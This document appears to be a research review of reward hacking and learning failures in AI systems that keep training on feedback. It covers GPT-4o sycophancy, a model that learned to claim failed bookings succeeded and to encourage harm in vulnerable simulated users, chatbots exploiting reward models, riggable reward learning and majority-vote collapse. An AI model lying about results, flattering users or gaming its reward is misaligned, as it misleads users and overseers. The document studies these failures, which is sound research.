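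OpenAI monitored early usage, user feedback and internal signals for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives. On Monday it began returning to the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

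### Logging errors in a security-testing agent

*The Fly That Stopped* (Moutesidis, 2026) catalogues reward faults in a program that runs security tools against practice web applications. Moutesidis is an independent researcher reporting on his own program, which he ran in local labs without live users. But the program's recording and accounting errors are simple enough that they could occur in any system that computes rewards from logs.

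The agent earned a novelty reward for each action it hadn't tried before. Some tools didn't take a web address as input, so the log recorded an empty address for them. The check for repeated actions then failed, and the agent received the novelty reward every time it reran the same tool. Moutesidis discovered this when two versions of the agent each ran one tool over and over, though it failed every time, yet one scored +44.4 and the other −8.1. The scores differed because the log held an address for only one of the two tools. He repaired the log, but the learning agents had already trained on the false rewards, so he had to rerun the whole comparison.

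After the log was repaired, one learning method appeared to earn more reward than the others. The scoring penalised skipped actions, and this method had avoided the penalty by switching to a tool that often returned errors. It spent 14 to 21 steps per run on errors, compared with 4 to 9 for the others. When Moutesidis recalculated the scores without this penalty, the order reversed in every comparison between learning methods. In another round of tests, missing software produced about 777 error records for a tool that had never reached any target, so the error count partly measured the test environment.

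He responded with stricter rules for later rounds, including a search for empty addresses and a requirement that no error records remain. He also removed both sources of repeated tool failure in the final round. The three adaptive methods then collected equal amounts of evidence in all 15 matched comparisons, so their earlier differences had mostly come from how they handled broken tools.

### Experiments with user feedback

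*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which researchers deliberately increased the pressure on a model to please users. They repeatedly trained a safety-tuned model with 8 billion weights on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave low ratings when the assistant admitted the error, and within a few rounds of training the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

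In a setting modelled on therapy, only 2% of the simulated users responded favourably to harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from their character descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while behaving properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the trained model and the original. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm in this setting.

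Williams and colleagues also had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false claims about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the trip. The filter often failed to remove these conversations. The study shows that models can learn such strategies when feedback rewards them, but not how often real people give such feedback, because the researchers wrote the simulated users to be exploitable.

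In later work with real users at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*) trained a reward model to predict when people would give a chatbot's message a heart, or "Love" reaction, which about one message in a thousand receives. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to return in the second week. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight their training gave to predicted hearts, and tested each on at least a million live prompts.

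| Weight on hearts | Hearts from live users | Responses containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% | baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The model trained with the highest weight on predicted hearts sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and in a few cases said goodbye turn after turn. The goodbyes came from the training data, where messages with "bye" had received hearts twice as often as the average message because people often leave a heart as they end a conversation. Han and colleagues found the problem by reading responses. They limited it by using a lower weight, and suggest that future training should reward predicted hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness.

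The goodbyes can explain only a small part of the rise in hearts. They appeared in about 2 more messages per hundred, and if each attracted hearts at twice the average rate, the total would rise by only about 2%. Han and colleagues attribute much of the change to a more cheerful tone. That is much harder to assess than the use of "bye", because extra cheerfulness could be a real improvement for users or just another way of collecting hearts. The helpfulness score gives some reason for concern, although it also comes from a reward model, trained on expert ratings.

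*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which live use did reveal a corrupted reward. Meta released successive versions of its character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Reward models scored version 12 above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, but in only 43.7% on internal traffic. In a week-long live test, one measure of engagement barely changed and the other fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model. It now treats a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two kinds of traffic, as a warning. The next three versions stayed within the 65% limit and engagement rose again, but a threshold based on so few releases is only a rule of thumb.

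The same team advises against training directly on predicted thumbs-up clicks. Users tend to click at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. They also rarely reward a clarifying question, because they wait for the final answer, so the signal favours long answers over questions. Composer, by contrast, asked too many questions. Live feedback doesn't always have the same bias, so a developer can't rely on a single correction chosen in advance.

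### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more faults to exploit, but argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users want to finish their work and react badly if it goes wrong, so each attempt to cheat becomes a kind of bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition.

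The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a video recommender, similarly argues that direct user feedback reduces reward hacking compared with a reward model, because the feedback reflects real preferences. In its live test, training on direct feedback raised watch time by 0.610%, compared with 0.537% for the reward model.

A reward model may predict users' reactions wrongly, as in version 12 of Meta's chatbots, and direct feedback can correct this error. But users' real reactions may also differ from the true reward. For example, people may watch for longer without being glad that they did.

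Cursor's argument is strongest for failures that users notice and dislike. If Composer's code crashes while the programmer is still working on it, the programmer will probably delete the edit or complain, and the reward falls as it should. The argument is weaker for faults that appear after the feedback has arrived. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour, but a bug may take weeks to appear. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a complete result. That should help with faults visible in the result, but not with those that neither the user nor the tests can detect.

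Cursor's argument fails when users like the bad behavior. In OpenAI's A/B test, users' reactions supported releasing a sycophantic model. Real use did expose the problem within days, after offline evaluations had missed it, which is a good reason to watch a model closely after release. But OpenAI had to look beyond its average ratings and reconsider what the feedback meant. An automatic training loop using the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal would have kept rewarding agreeable answers.

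Users also can't correct a model through data that its developers throw away. Composer's broken tool calls may have annoyed many programmers, but this couldn't lower the reward while Cursor discarded those examples. A programmer who gives up and switches to another product may also leave no dissatisfied follow-up to count. Cursor says it discovered the problem with clarifying questions through monitoring, which showed a change in the editing rate that the reward function had failed to prevent.

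Fast updates leave less time to discover such problems. OpenAI took about two days after the full release to recognise that GPT-4o's behaviour was wrong. In that time, Cursor at its fastest pace could produce nine new checkpoints, each trained on reactions to the one before.

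## Rewards that the agent can steer or produce itself

Cursor and OpenAI chose how to turn users' reactions into rewards, and their models learned whatever behaviour those choices rewarded. An agent has more influence over its reward if it is still learning what that reward is, because its actions help determine what feedback it gets. It has even more if its own answers set the reward. Both kinds of reward can be self-reinforcing, as the agent's behaviour shifts them towards what it already favours.

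### Learning the reward while acting on it

A reward is often hard to write down, so designers may let the agent learn it from people, for example through questions and corrections. Usually the agent learns the reward first and pursues it afterwards. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines an agent that does both at once, as a continual learner might. The agent tries to maximise whatever reward it ends up with, so a person's answer is both evidence of what the person wants and something that determines how easily the agent can get a high reward.

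In the paper's main example, a child learns which career to pursue by asking one parent, whose answer decides it. The example assumes that reward is easier to earn in banking, so the child gets 10 with the "banker" reward and 1 with the "doctor" reward. How much the child can steer the outcome depends on what the parents would answer.

| What the parents would answer | Chance of "banker" if the child asks the mother | Chance of "banker" if the child asks the father | Type of learning process |
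|---|---|---|---|
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

A learning process is unriggable if no policy changes the reward function that the agent expects, on average, to end up with. If the mother would certainly answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose its own reward function by choosing which parent to ask.

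An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition. The reward depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's actions can reveal those facts but not change them. In symbols, each possible environment comes with fixed probabilities for the reward functions R, and the agent averages them using its current beliefs:

P(R | history) = Σ P(R | environment) × P(environment | history)

The last factor follows Bayes' rule, so the agent learns the reward as it would any other fact. If the parents always agree, either can tell the child which of two worlds it lives in.

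If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, asking either parent gives a 50% chance of "banker", so the child can't change the average result by choosing whom to ask. But no fact about the world determines the reward. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain of "banker", while a child who asks the father becomes certain of "doctor". For a fact about that world to determine the reward, the probability of "banker" in it would have to be both 1 and 0.

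Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove that any unriggable process has the same best policy as some uninfluenceable one, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. An unriggable process can still lead to bad behaviour. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards without swapping the colours, so that it gets its reward if the other side wins. Each reward still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable, but the agent can now earn its reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

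### Accepting a certain loss

A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward it might have. Suppose the mother would certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother now reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right.

| Choice | Score under "banker" | Score under "doctor" | Reward function learned | Score the child gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
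| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 under either reward. The child still asks the mother, because her answer makes "banker" the reward and 9 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, and they prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never does it. But if a process is riggable, its reward functions can always be replaced by others for which the best policy does. A riggable process may therefore seem harmless with the rewards its designers tested and fail with different ones.

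A coding assistant could face the same choice if it learns what a team wants from whichever reviewer it consults. If one reviewer approves almost anything, the assistant gains by waiting for that reviewer, even when the delay helps nobody.

### The counterfactual remedy and its cost

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate their remedy with an agent told to maximise the reward written in an envelope. The agent cannot influence a reward that someone wrote an hour ago, but if someone will write it in an hour, the agent can write the note itself. The remedy is to have the agent maximise the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched it on. The agent can still forge a note, but the forgery gives it no information about what the person would have written.

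More generally, the designers pick a default policy and define the true reward as the reward the agent would have learned by following that policy. This makes any learning process uninfluenceable.

The paper tests the remedy on a small grid. Money lies one square above the agent, and a stethoscope lies one square below it. The father stands one square to the left, and the mother stands two squares to the right. Each move subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer defines the true reward. An agent that has asked nobody treats "banker" and "doctor" as equally likely.

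| What the parents would answer | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate of its reward | Its true reward | True reward with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

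The agent does worst when both parents would say "doctor". Its training has already shown that asking leads to the less rewarding career, and the money counts for half of 10 as long as it doesn't ask, so it never asks. Composer's broken tool calls had a similar effect, because they kept evidence of its failures out of the training data.

The remedy has a serious drawback. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify at run time "will almost certainly be riggable". An agent that can affect what people see can usually affect how they correct it. To avoid this, designers would have to settle much in advance, including what counts as a "parent" and as "asking". The agent would also have to estimate what would have happened under the default policy, which is easy on a grid but hard in a company's codebase.

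The conclusion about run-time correction is a judgement, not one of the paper's theorems. The theory also assumes an agent that knows the relevant probabilities and finds the best policy, and a weaker agent may never discover how to steer its reward learning. But the conflict is real for continual learners, since Cursor fixed both of Composer's reward faults by changing the training while the model was in use. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for a learning process that is "almost unriggable" but still easy to modify.

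### Rewarding agreement with the majority

Some training methods replace human feedback with an intrinsic reward, computed from the model's own outputs. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a language model answers the same problem several times. TTRL treats the most common answer as correct and gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it matches and 0 otherwise. The method needs no answer key, which makes it attractive where expert labels are expensive or nobody knows the answer.

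This process is riggable, because the model's policy determines which answer counts as correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model could collect the reward by answering "0" to every maths problem. It could end up doing this without planning to, because each round of training makes the latest winning answer more likely.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive the size of this effect. They start from a standard training objective, which is the average reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the current policy. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best policy for this objective multiplies the probability of each response by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If p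 is the total probability of responses that give the majority answer, those responses have a reward of 1 and all others 0, so

new p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. The vote is only a sample from the model's existing distribution over answers, but the model updates as if the vote were outside evidence that is e^(1/β) times more likely if the majority answer is right than if it is wrong.

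Suppose β is 1, a wrong answer has 40% of the probability, and the correct one has 35%. A full step means training the policy until it is the best one for the current vote.

| Answer | Start | After 1 full step | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority | 40% | 64% | 83% | 93% |
| Correct answer | 35% | 21% | 10% | 4% |
| All other answers | 25% | 15% | 7% | 3% |

The average reward equals the majority answer's share, so it rises from 0.40 to 0.93 while accuracy falls from 35% to 4%. If the correct answer had started with the 40% share, accuracy would have risen to 93%.

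The growth compounds because each step measures the penalty from the latest policy. A penalty tied permanently to the original model would stop the wrong answer's growth at 64% when β is 1, but it gives little protection when β is small. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) reports that the original TTRL used a coefficient of 0.001. With that value, the formula gives a limit of practically 100%.

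### The sharpening theorem

Sharpening is training that concentrates probability on answers the model already preferred. He et al. prove that majority-vote training sharpens a model completely if the majority answer stays the same throughout and every update makes it more probable. They conclude that this answer's probability approaches 1 geometrically, with the combined probability of all other answers multiplied by e^(−1/β) at each step.

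The second assumption is too weak as the main text gives it. A probability that goes from 40% to 45%, 47.5%, 48.75% and so on rises at every update and never reaches 50%. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger condition: each update must cover at least some fixed fraction η of the distance to the full step. The remainder then shrinks, once it is small, by a factor of about

1 − η × (1 − e^(−1/β))

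or less per update. This equals e^(−1/β) only if η is 1, meaning that every update is a full step. With β at 1, a full step leaves about 37% of the remainder. If each update covers only a tenth of the distance, about 94% is left, and halving the remainder takes about eleven updates.

The assumption of a stable majority is less reliable when the vote is small. With only eight attempts per problem, an answer with a probability of 35% will often beat one with 40%. He et al. tested the assumption on four maths problems with 1,024 attempts each. The most common answer started with 7% to 15% of the attempts, never lost its lead, and had more than 98% after 50 updates. This supports the theorem for large votes, but the main experiments used eight attempts per problem.

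The same paper extends the analysis to rewards based on confidence instead of votes. These may reward a model for giving its whole response a high probability, for having low entropy at each token, or for self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token predictions are from a uniform distribution. All of them favour outputs to which the model already assigns high probability, although they fail in different ways in practice.

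### Rising reward, falling accuracy

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open language model, on about 17,000 maths problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training on the correct answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while test accuracy fell, and the rewards agreed less and less with the answer key.

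Four other intrinsic rewards also rose and then fell.

| Reward | How training failed |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Gradual decline |
| Probability of the whole response | Very short responses |
| Average log-probability of the response | Repetitive text |
| Low entropy at each token | Repetitive text |

The responses are short because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every extra token lowers it. Averaging over tokens removes this penalty on length, but a model can then raise the average by repeating easily predicted words.

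The team varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty strength and number of attempts to see whether poor settings caused the decline. Some settings delayed it considerably, but it still occurred under nearly all the settings tried. The most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, whereas a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been trained on worked solutions kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout. He et al. attribute such differences to how well a model's initial confidence matches correctness. They measure this match by the time to failure, which they call the Model Collapse Step.

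They also trained the model on single problems, using the average log-probability reward. In 22 of 25 cases, training did not change whether the model's preferred answer was correct. The preferred answer changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one. In the two that improved, the attempt with the highest reward was usually correct even though the model's preferred answer was initially wrong. Training can therefore correct the preferred answer, but only if the model is already more confident in its correct attempts.

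### Small datasets and useful mistakes

Not every training run collapses. He and colleagues trained on subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems, each for 600 steps. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the reward rose while the true score fell. The contrast between 32 and 512 problems held in all three repetitions.

The model could improve even when the votes were wrong. In another run, the team chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, none of the votes matched the answer key, yet the model had improved on two sets of competition problems it hadn't trained on.

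The proposed explanation is that training on a few problems changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the model trained on 32 problems had a KL divergence of 0.057 from the original, about half that of the model trained on 512. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) gives a related explanation, that collapse spreads because the model uses the same weights for every problem, so an update on one changes its answers to others. It derives a size threshold for this effect.

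However, a model trained on a small dataset can settle on wrong answers to the problems in that dataset. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model adapting to AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems. Almost all of its majority answers were wrong, yet their share of the votes approached 100%, and validation accuracy fell to zero. This is compatible with the gains that He and colleagues found, because those gains were on other problems. Their model also ended up agreeing on wrong answers to the 32 problems it trained on.

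The gains on other problems are also limited. In one test, He and colleagues trained a model on six problems whose highest-reward attempts were mostly wrong, and its answers to two unseen problems changed from wrong to right. These were the same two problems on which the model had improved when trained on them directly, so its confidence was already known to favour the right attempts there.

A continual learner can't rely on small datasets for long, because new problems keep arriving. If an assistant carries its weights forward from one batch of problems to the next, it is in effect training on a growing dataset. Resetting the weights after each batch would keep it close to the safe case.

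### Combining several intrinsic rewards

Rewards with different weaknesses may be harder to exploit when combined. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) gave a model one reward for answers that agreed with its other attempts and another for self-certainty. They scaled the two separately because the self-certainty reward otherwise dominated the updates.

When agreement was the only reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 75% accuracy on a set of school maths problems, then dropped from 72% to zero between steps 120 and 140 as its responses grew longer. When self-certainty was the only reward, its responses shrank from about 990 tokens to about 100, and its accuracy also fell to zero. With both rewards, accuracy stayed between 65% and 73% until step 200 but fell to 1% by step 260.

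Joarder and colleagues therefore also added KL-Cov, which penalises changes in the probabilities of the 2% of tokens that contribute most to the loss of entropy. With this addition, the model still had 89% of its peak accuracy after 340 steps, and a model with 7 billion weights showed no decline over 240 steps.

A longer run could still end in collapse. Each of these results comes from a single run, and Joarder and colleagues claim only resistance to collapse over the periods they tested. The 340 steps covered about 43,000 prompts, counting repeats, whereas the most stable run by He and colleagues went through about 68,000 before it failed. The comparison is rough because the models and data differ.

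Zhang and colleagues instead reward the reasoning that leads to an answer. At each step of a solution, they check which of the sampled final answers the model gives the highest probability. In correct solutions, this tends to be the solution's own final answer from early on, so these solutions get a higher reward. A curiosity bonus also encourages less predictable reasoning. A Llama model with 3 billion weights scored 51.2% on a maths benchmark after this training, against 51.8% after training with correct answers. But the probabilities still come from the model, so if it gives the same wrong answer the highest probability from the first step to the last, its reasoning gets the full reward for consistency.

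### What exploration can and cannot prevent

A training method can also reward rare answers, so that the majority doesn't take over completely. Hwang and Hwang calculate how large this bonus has to be. Suppose a model makes G attempts at a problem, and all but one give the same answer. The majority answer earns 1 more than the rare one from the vote. The bonus is −log(share of attempts) times a coefficient c, so the rare answer earns c × log(G − 1) more from the bonus. It comes out ahead if

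c > 1 / log(G − 1)

With eight attempts, the threshold is about 0.51, but it also depends on where the bonus enters the calculation. GRPO, a common training algorithm, divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. In the example, that deviation is about 0.33, so the division triples the majority's advantage. A bonus added afterwards needs a coefficient of about 1.55 to overcome that advantage.

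Hwang and Hwang tested this on 128 maths problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. Without a bonus, between 66% and 79% of the problems they measured had collapsed onto one answer after 200 steps. When a bonus with a coefficient of 0.6 was added before the division, at most 2% had. Adding the same bonus after the division prevented almost none of the collapse.

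The bonus kept correct answers among the model's attempts but made any single attempt less likely to be correct. At least one of 32 attempts was correct 71% of the time with the bonus and 56% without it, while a single attempt was correct 37% of the time with the bonus and 48% without. A separate model that picked the best of 32 attempts was right 57% of the time with the bonus and 53% without, but it had been right 60% of the time before any training.

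No bonus of this kind can overturn a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang prove that training that treats all answers alike preserves their order of probability. To overtake the wrong answer, the correct one would first have to become equally probable, and from then on the two would be treated identically and stay equal. A correct answer at 35% can therefore survive alongside a wrong one at 40%, but it can't overtake it.

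The proof covers only average updates on one problem in isolation. In the experiments where problems shared weights, the leading answer sometimes changed. But that process doesn't favour the correct answer, so reliably correcting a wrong majority requires information that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

### External verifiers

An external verifier provides such information. Because checking a solution is often much easier than finding it, He and colleagues favour rewards from tools such as compilers and proof checkers. Unlike the model's votes, a proof checker's rules stay the same as the model changes. But a fixed verifier can check too little, as in the digit-replacement experiment by Moya and colleagues.

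He and colleagues also tried self-verification, in which the model judges its own solutions. The task was to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, which takes only simple arithmetic to check. Accuracy rose further than with the average log-probability reward. Around step 200 the model's verdicts became less reliable, which He and colleagues interpret as the model trying to exploit its own checks. The verdicts' reliability then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the true score kept rising.

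The result depended on how well the model could follow instructions. The accuracy of a version trained to follow them rose from just over 60% to more than 80%, and this version improved with both of the checking prompts tested, while the base model improved with only one.

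## Over-confident priors, and why experience may never correct them

An external verifier gives a model evidence that its own votes can't provide. But evidence corrects a false belief only if the agent's prior assigns the truth some probability and the agent takes actions that reveal the evidence. If either condition fails, the agent can keep learning indefinitely without correcting the belief.

The phrase "over-confident prior" covers three problems. The prior may be so concentrated that data corrects it only slowly. It may give the truth zero probability, so data never corrects it. Or it may be wrong about actions that the agent never takes, so the agent never gets the data that would correct it.

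### Two slot machines

A bandit problem is a repeated choice between slot machines, or arms, whose payout rates the agent has to learn. Suppose arm A pays 1 half the time and the agent knows this. Arm B pays 1 on 80% of pulls, but the agent starts with a Beta(1, 99) prior for B's rate, which works like a tally of 1 payout and 99 failures. The agent therefore estimates B's rate as 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. Each pull of B then adds one to either the payout count or the failure count.

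If someone makes the agent pull B n times, about 0.8n of the pulls pay out, and the estimate becomes

(1 + 0.8n) / (100 + n)

This passes 50% once 0.3n exceeds 49, so B looks better than A after about 164 pulls, even though the prior put the probability of B paying more than half the time at only 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰.

Now suppose the agent considers only two possibilities, that B pays 1% of the time or 5%, and starts with the two equally likely. Each payout multiplies the odds in favour of 5% by five, and each failure multiplies them by 0.96. After eight payouts in ten pulls, the odds are about 360,000 to 1 that B pays 5%. If B really paid 5%, fewer than two in a billion runs of ten pulls would produce that many payouts. This doesn't lower the agent's confidence, because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses on the agent's list with each other. More pulls make the agent more certain that B pays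 5%, even though that is false. The agent's model is misspecified, which means that its set of hypotheses does not contain the truth.

A greedy agent, which always pulls the arm with the higher estimate, never corrects the Beta(1, 99) prior. It estimates B's rate at 1% and A's at 50%, so it pulls A, learns nothing about B and makes the same choice again. It loses an average of 0.3 per step for as long as it runs. This can happen with a less extreme prior too. A Beta(2, 3) prior puts B's rate at 40% and gives B a 31% chance of being the better arm. Two payouts in a row would raise B's estimate above A's, but the greedy agent never pulls B.

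Random exploration helps if the prior gives the truth some probability. An agent that picks an arm at random on one step in ten pulls B on one step in twenty, so it needs about 3,300 steps to make the 164 pulls. A coding assistant that tries a rewrite on one request in a thousand would need 164,000 requests to overcome an equally strong prior against rewrites. Exploration can't help the agent that allows only for 1% and 5% unless someone adds other values to its list.

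### The dogmatic prior

The agent loses at most one payout each time it tries B. An agent may expect a far worse outcome if it departs from its habits, and that belief can keep it from ever gathering the evidence that would correct it. Leike and Hutter (2015) construct an extreme case in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

AIXI is an idealised agent that gives some probability to every environment a computer program can simulate and then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. If a program only has to predict a computable sequence of digits, the choice between priors this broad matters little, because switching from one to another changes the number of mistakes by no more than a constant. An agent that acts has no such guarantee, because it generally doesn't learn the value of the actions it doesn't take.

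The construction starts from any policy that a computer can carry out, such as "always patch, never rewrite". It then combines two hypotheses:

- Under the ordinary hypothesis, the world behaves as some standard all-inclusive prior predicts.
- Under the "hell" hypothesis, the world behaves in exactly the same way while the agent follows the policy, but every reward after the first departure is 0, forever.

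For a small number ε, the prior gives the hell hypothesis a probability of 1/(1 + ε) and the ordinary one ε/(1 + ε). If ε is 0.1, these are about 91% and 9%.

As long as the agent complies, both hypotheses assign the same probability to everything it observes, so Bayes' rule multiplies both by the same factor and the hell hypothesis stays at 91% even after a million steps. The value of a policy is a weighted average of future rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, so a departure is worth at most 0.91 × 0 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.09. The two hypotheses agree about compliance, so it is worth whatever the ordinary hypothesis predicts. If that is more than 0.1, compliance is the only optimal choice.

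The theorem therefore needs a computable policy, a history in which the agent has followed it so far, and an expected value above ε from continuing to follow it. It also assumes bounded rewards and finite sets of actions and observations. The agent departs from the policy only if the expected value of continuing falls to ε or below, and whoever designs the prior can make ε as small as they like. One non-zero reward after a departure would reduce the probability of hell to zero, but the agent can't receive that reward while it keeps following the policy.

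Leike and Hutter conclude that, with a suitable prior, AIXI performs within any chosen margin of any computable policy, however foolish, in every environment. They chose the prior to cause this failure, so the result doesn't show that training is likely to produce one like it. But a milder version of the problem can arise without anyone designing it. For example, if an assistant expects any rewrite to end in disaster and has only ever written patches, nothing in its own record can contradict that belief.

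### Thompson sampling and its price

An agent can escape the dogmatic prior by sometimes acting on hypotheses it thinks are unlikely. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, updates on the results and draws again. With ε at 0.1, it draws the ordinary hypothesis about one time in eleven. If a rewrite is the best action under that hypothesis, the agent tries one, and any reward above zero rules out the hell hypothesis.

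Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal, meaning that the value of the agent's policy approaches that of the best available policy. The proof assumes that the true environment is on the agent's list of possible environments, so the guarantee doesn't cover a misspecified model.

It also doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn soon. In the bandit, an agent with a Beta(1, 9) prior for B draws a rate above 50% about once in 512 attempts, which is often enough for a program that runs all day. With the Beta(1, 99) prior, the first such draw takes about 6 × 10²⁹ attempts on average. Random exploration would correct that prior after about 3,300 steps, because it doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs.

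The more serious problem arises where mistakes can't be undone. If the hell hypothesis is true, the agent loses all its future reward on the draw that tests it. An agent in hell can still count as asymptotically optimal, because it is compared with the best policy from its present position, and in hell every policy earns 0. Regret includes past losses, so Leike has to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes in order to bound it. With that assumption, average regret per step falls towards zero.

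A cleverer way to explore can't remove this difficulty. The two hypotheses make the same predictions until the first departure, so an agent that learns only from its own experience can't safely find out which is true. Leike and Hutter mention other remedies, including agents that value knowledge for its own sake and agents that favour optimistic hypotheses, but these also work by making the agent try what it would otherwise avoid. A designer can instead supply evidence from outside, for instance by letting the agent rewrite code in a copy of the system where a disaster does no harm.

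### When every available hypothesis is wrong

An agent with a misspecified model keeps updating, and its belief often settles. If the agent only observes, its belief concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth in KL divergence, by a theorem Robert Berk published in 1966. In the bandit, 5% is closer to 80% than 1% is, so the agent becomes certain of 5%.

If the agent also acts, its actions determine what data its hypotheses have to fit. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define a resting point for this process. For a single agent, a Berk–Nash equilibrium is a strategy for which some belief meets two conditions:

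1. The strategy is the best one available if the belief is true.
2. The belief gives probability only to the hypotheses that best fit the data this strategy produces. The best fit is the smallest KL divergence from the true outcomes, weighted by how often the strategy takes each action.

One example is an instructor who praises or criticises a student's first performance and then watches a second. The two performances are independent, and the feedback has no effect. An unusually good performance tends to be followed by a worse one only because most performances are closer to average. The instructor doesn't allow for this, and assumes that the second performance equals the first plus a fixed effect of praise or criticism, plus noise. Insincere feedback carries a penalty that grows with the distance of the first performance from the average.

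An instructor's behaviour and beliefs can reinforce each other. A sincere instructor praises only above-average performances, which lie on average 0.80 standard deviations above the mean, and criticises below-average ones. The next performance is average, so the instructor sees a fall of 0.80 after praise and a rise of 0.80 after criticism. Criticism therefore seems better than praise by 1.60. Suppose criticising a good performance carries a penalty of twice its distance above the mean. The instructor then starts criticising performances up to 0.80 above the mean. Praise now follows only very good performances, so the fall after praise looks even larger.

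The process settles when the instructor criticises about 81% of performances, including many good ones. By then the instructor believes that praise lowers the next performance by 1.43 and criticism raises it by 0.33. Both figures match the instructor's records exactly.

This error persists even though the instructor keeps using both praise and criticism. Exploration would help only if it made the choice of response independent of the first performance. An instructor who chose between praise and criticism by tossing a coin would see no average change in performance after either, and would no longer prefer criticism.

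Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour converges, it converges to such an equilibrium, but it may not converge. According to Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, the agent's belief eventually follows whichever hypotheses best fit the data from its past mix of actions. Each action can produce data that makes another action look better, and then the agent keeps switching forever. Even the proportions in which it takes its actions may never settle.

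Several hypotheses may also fit the data equally well. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) shows that Bayes' rule then tends to favour explanations that need fewer and less exact coincidences. In one example, a worker with poor results could have no ability, or have ability that bad circumstances exactly cancel. The first explanation needs one coincidence and the second needs two, so the worker comes to blame a lack of ability. This worker started with an open mind about both factors, whereas one who is certain of having high ability can only blame something else.

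### How certainty about oneself misdirects learning

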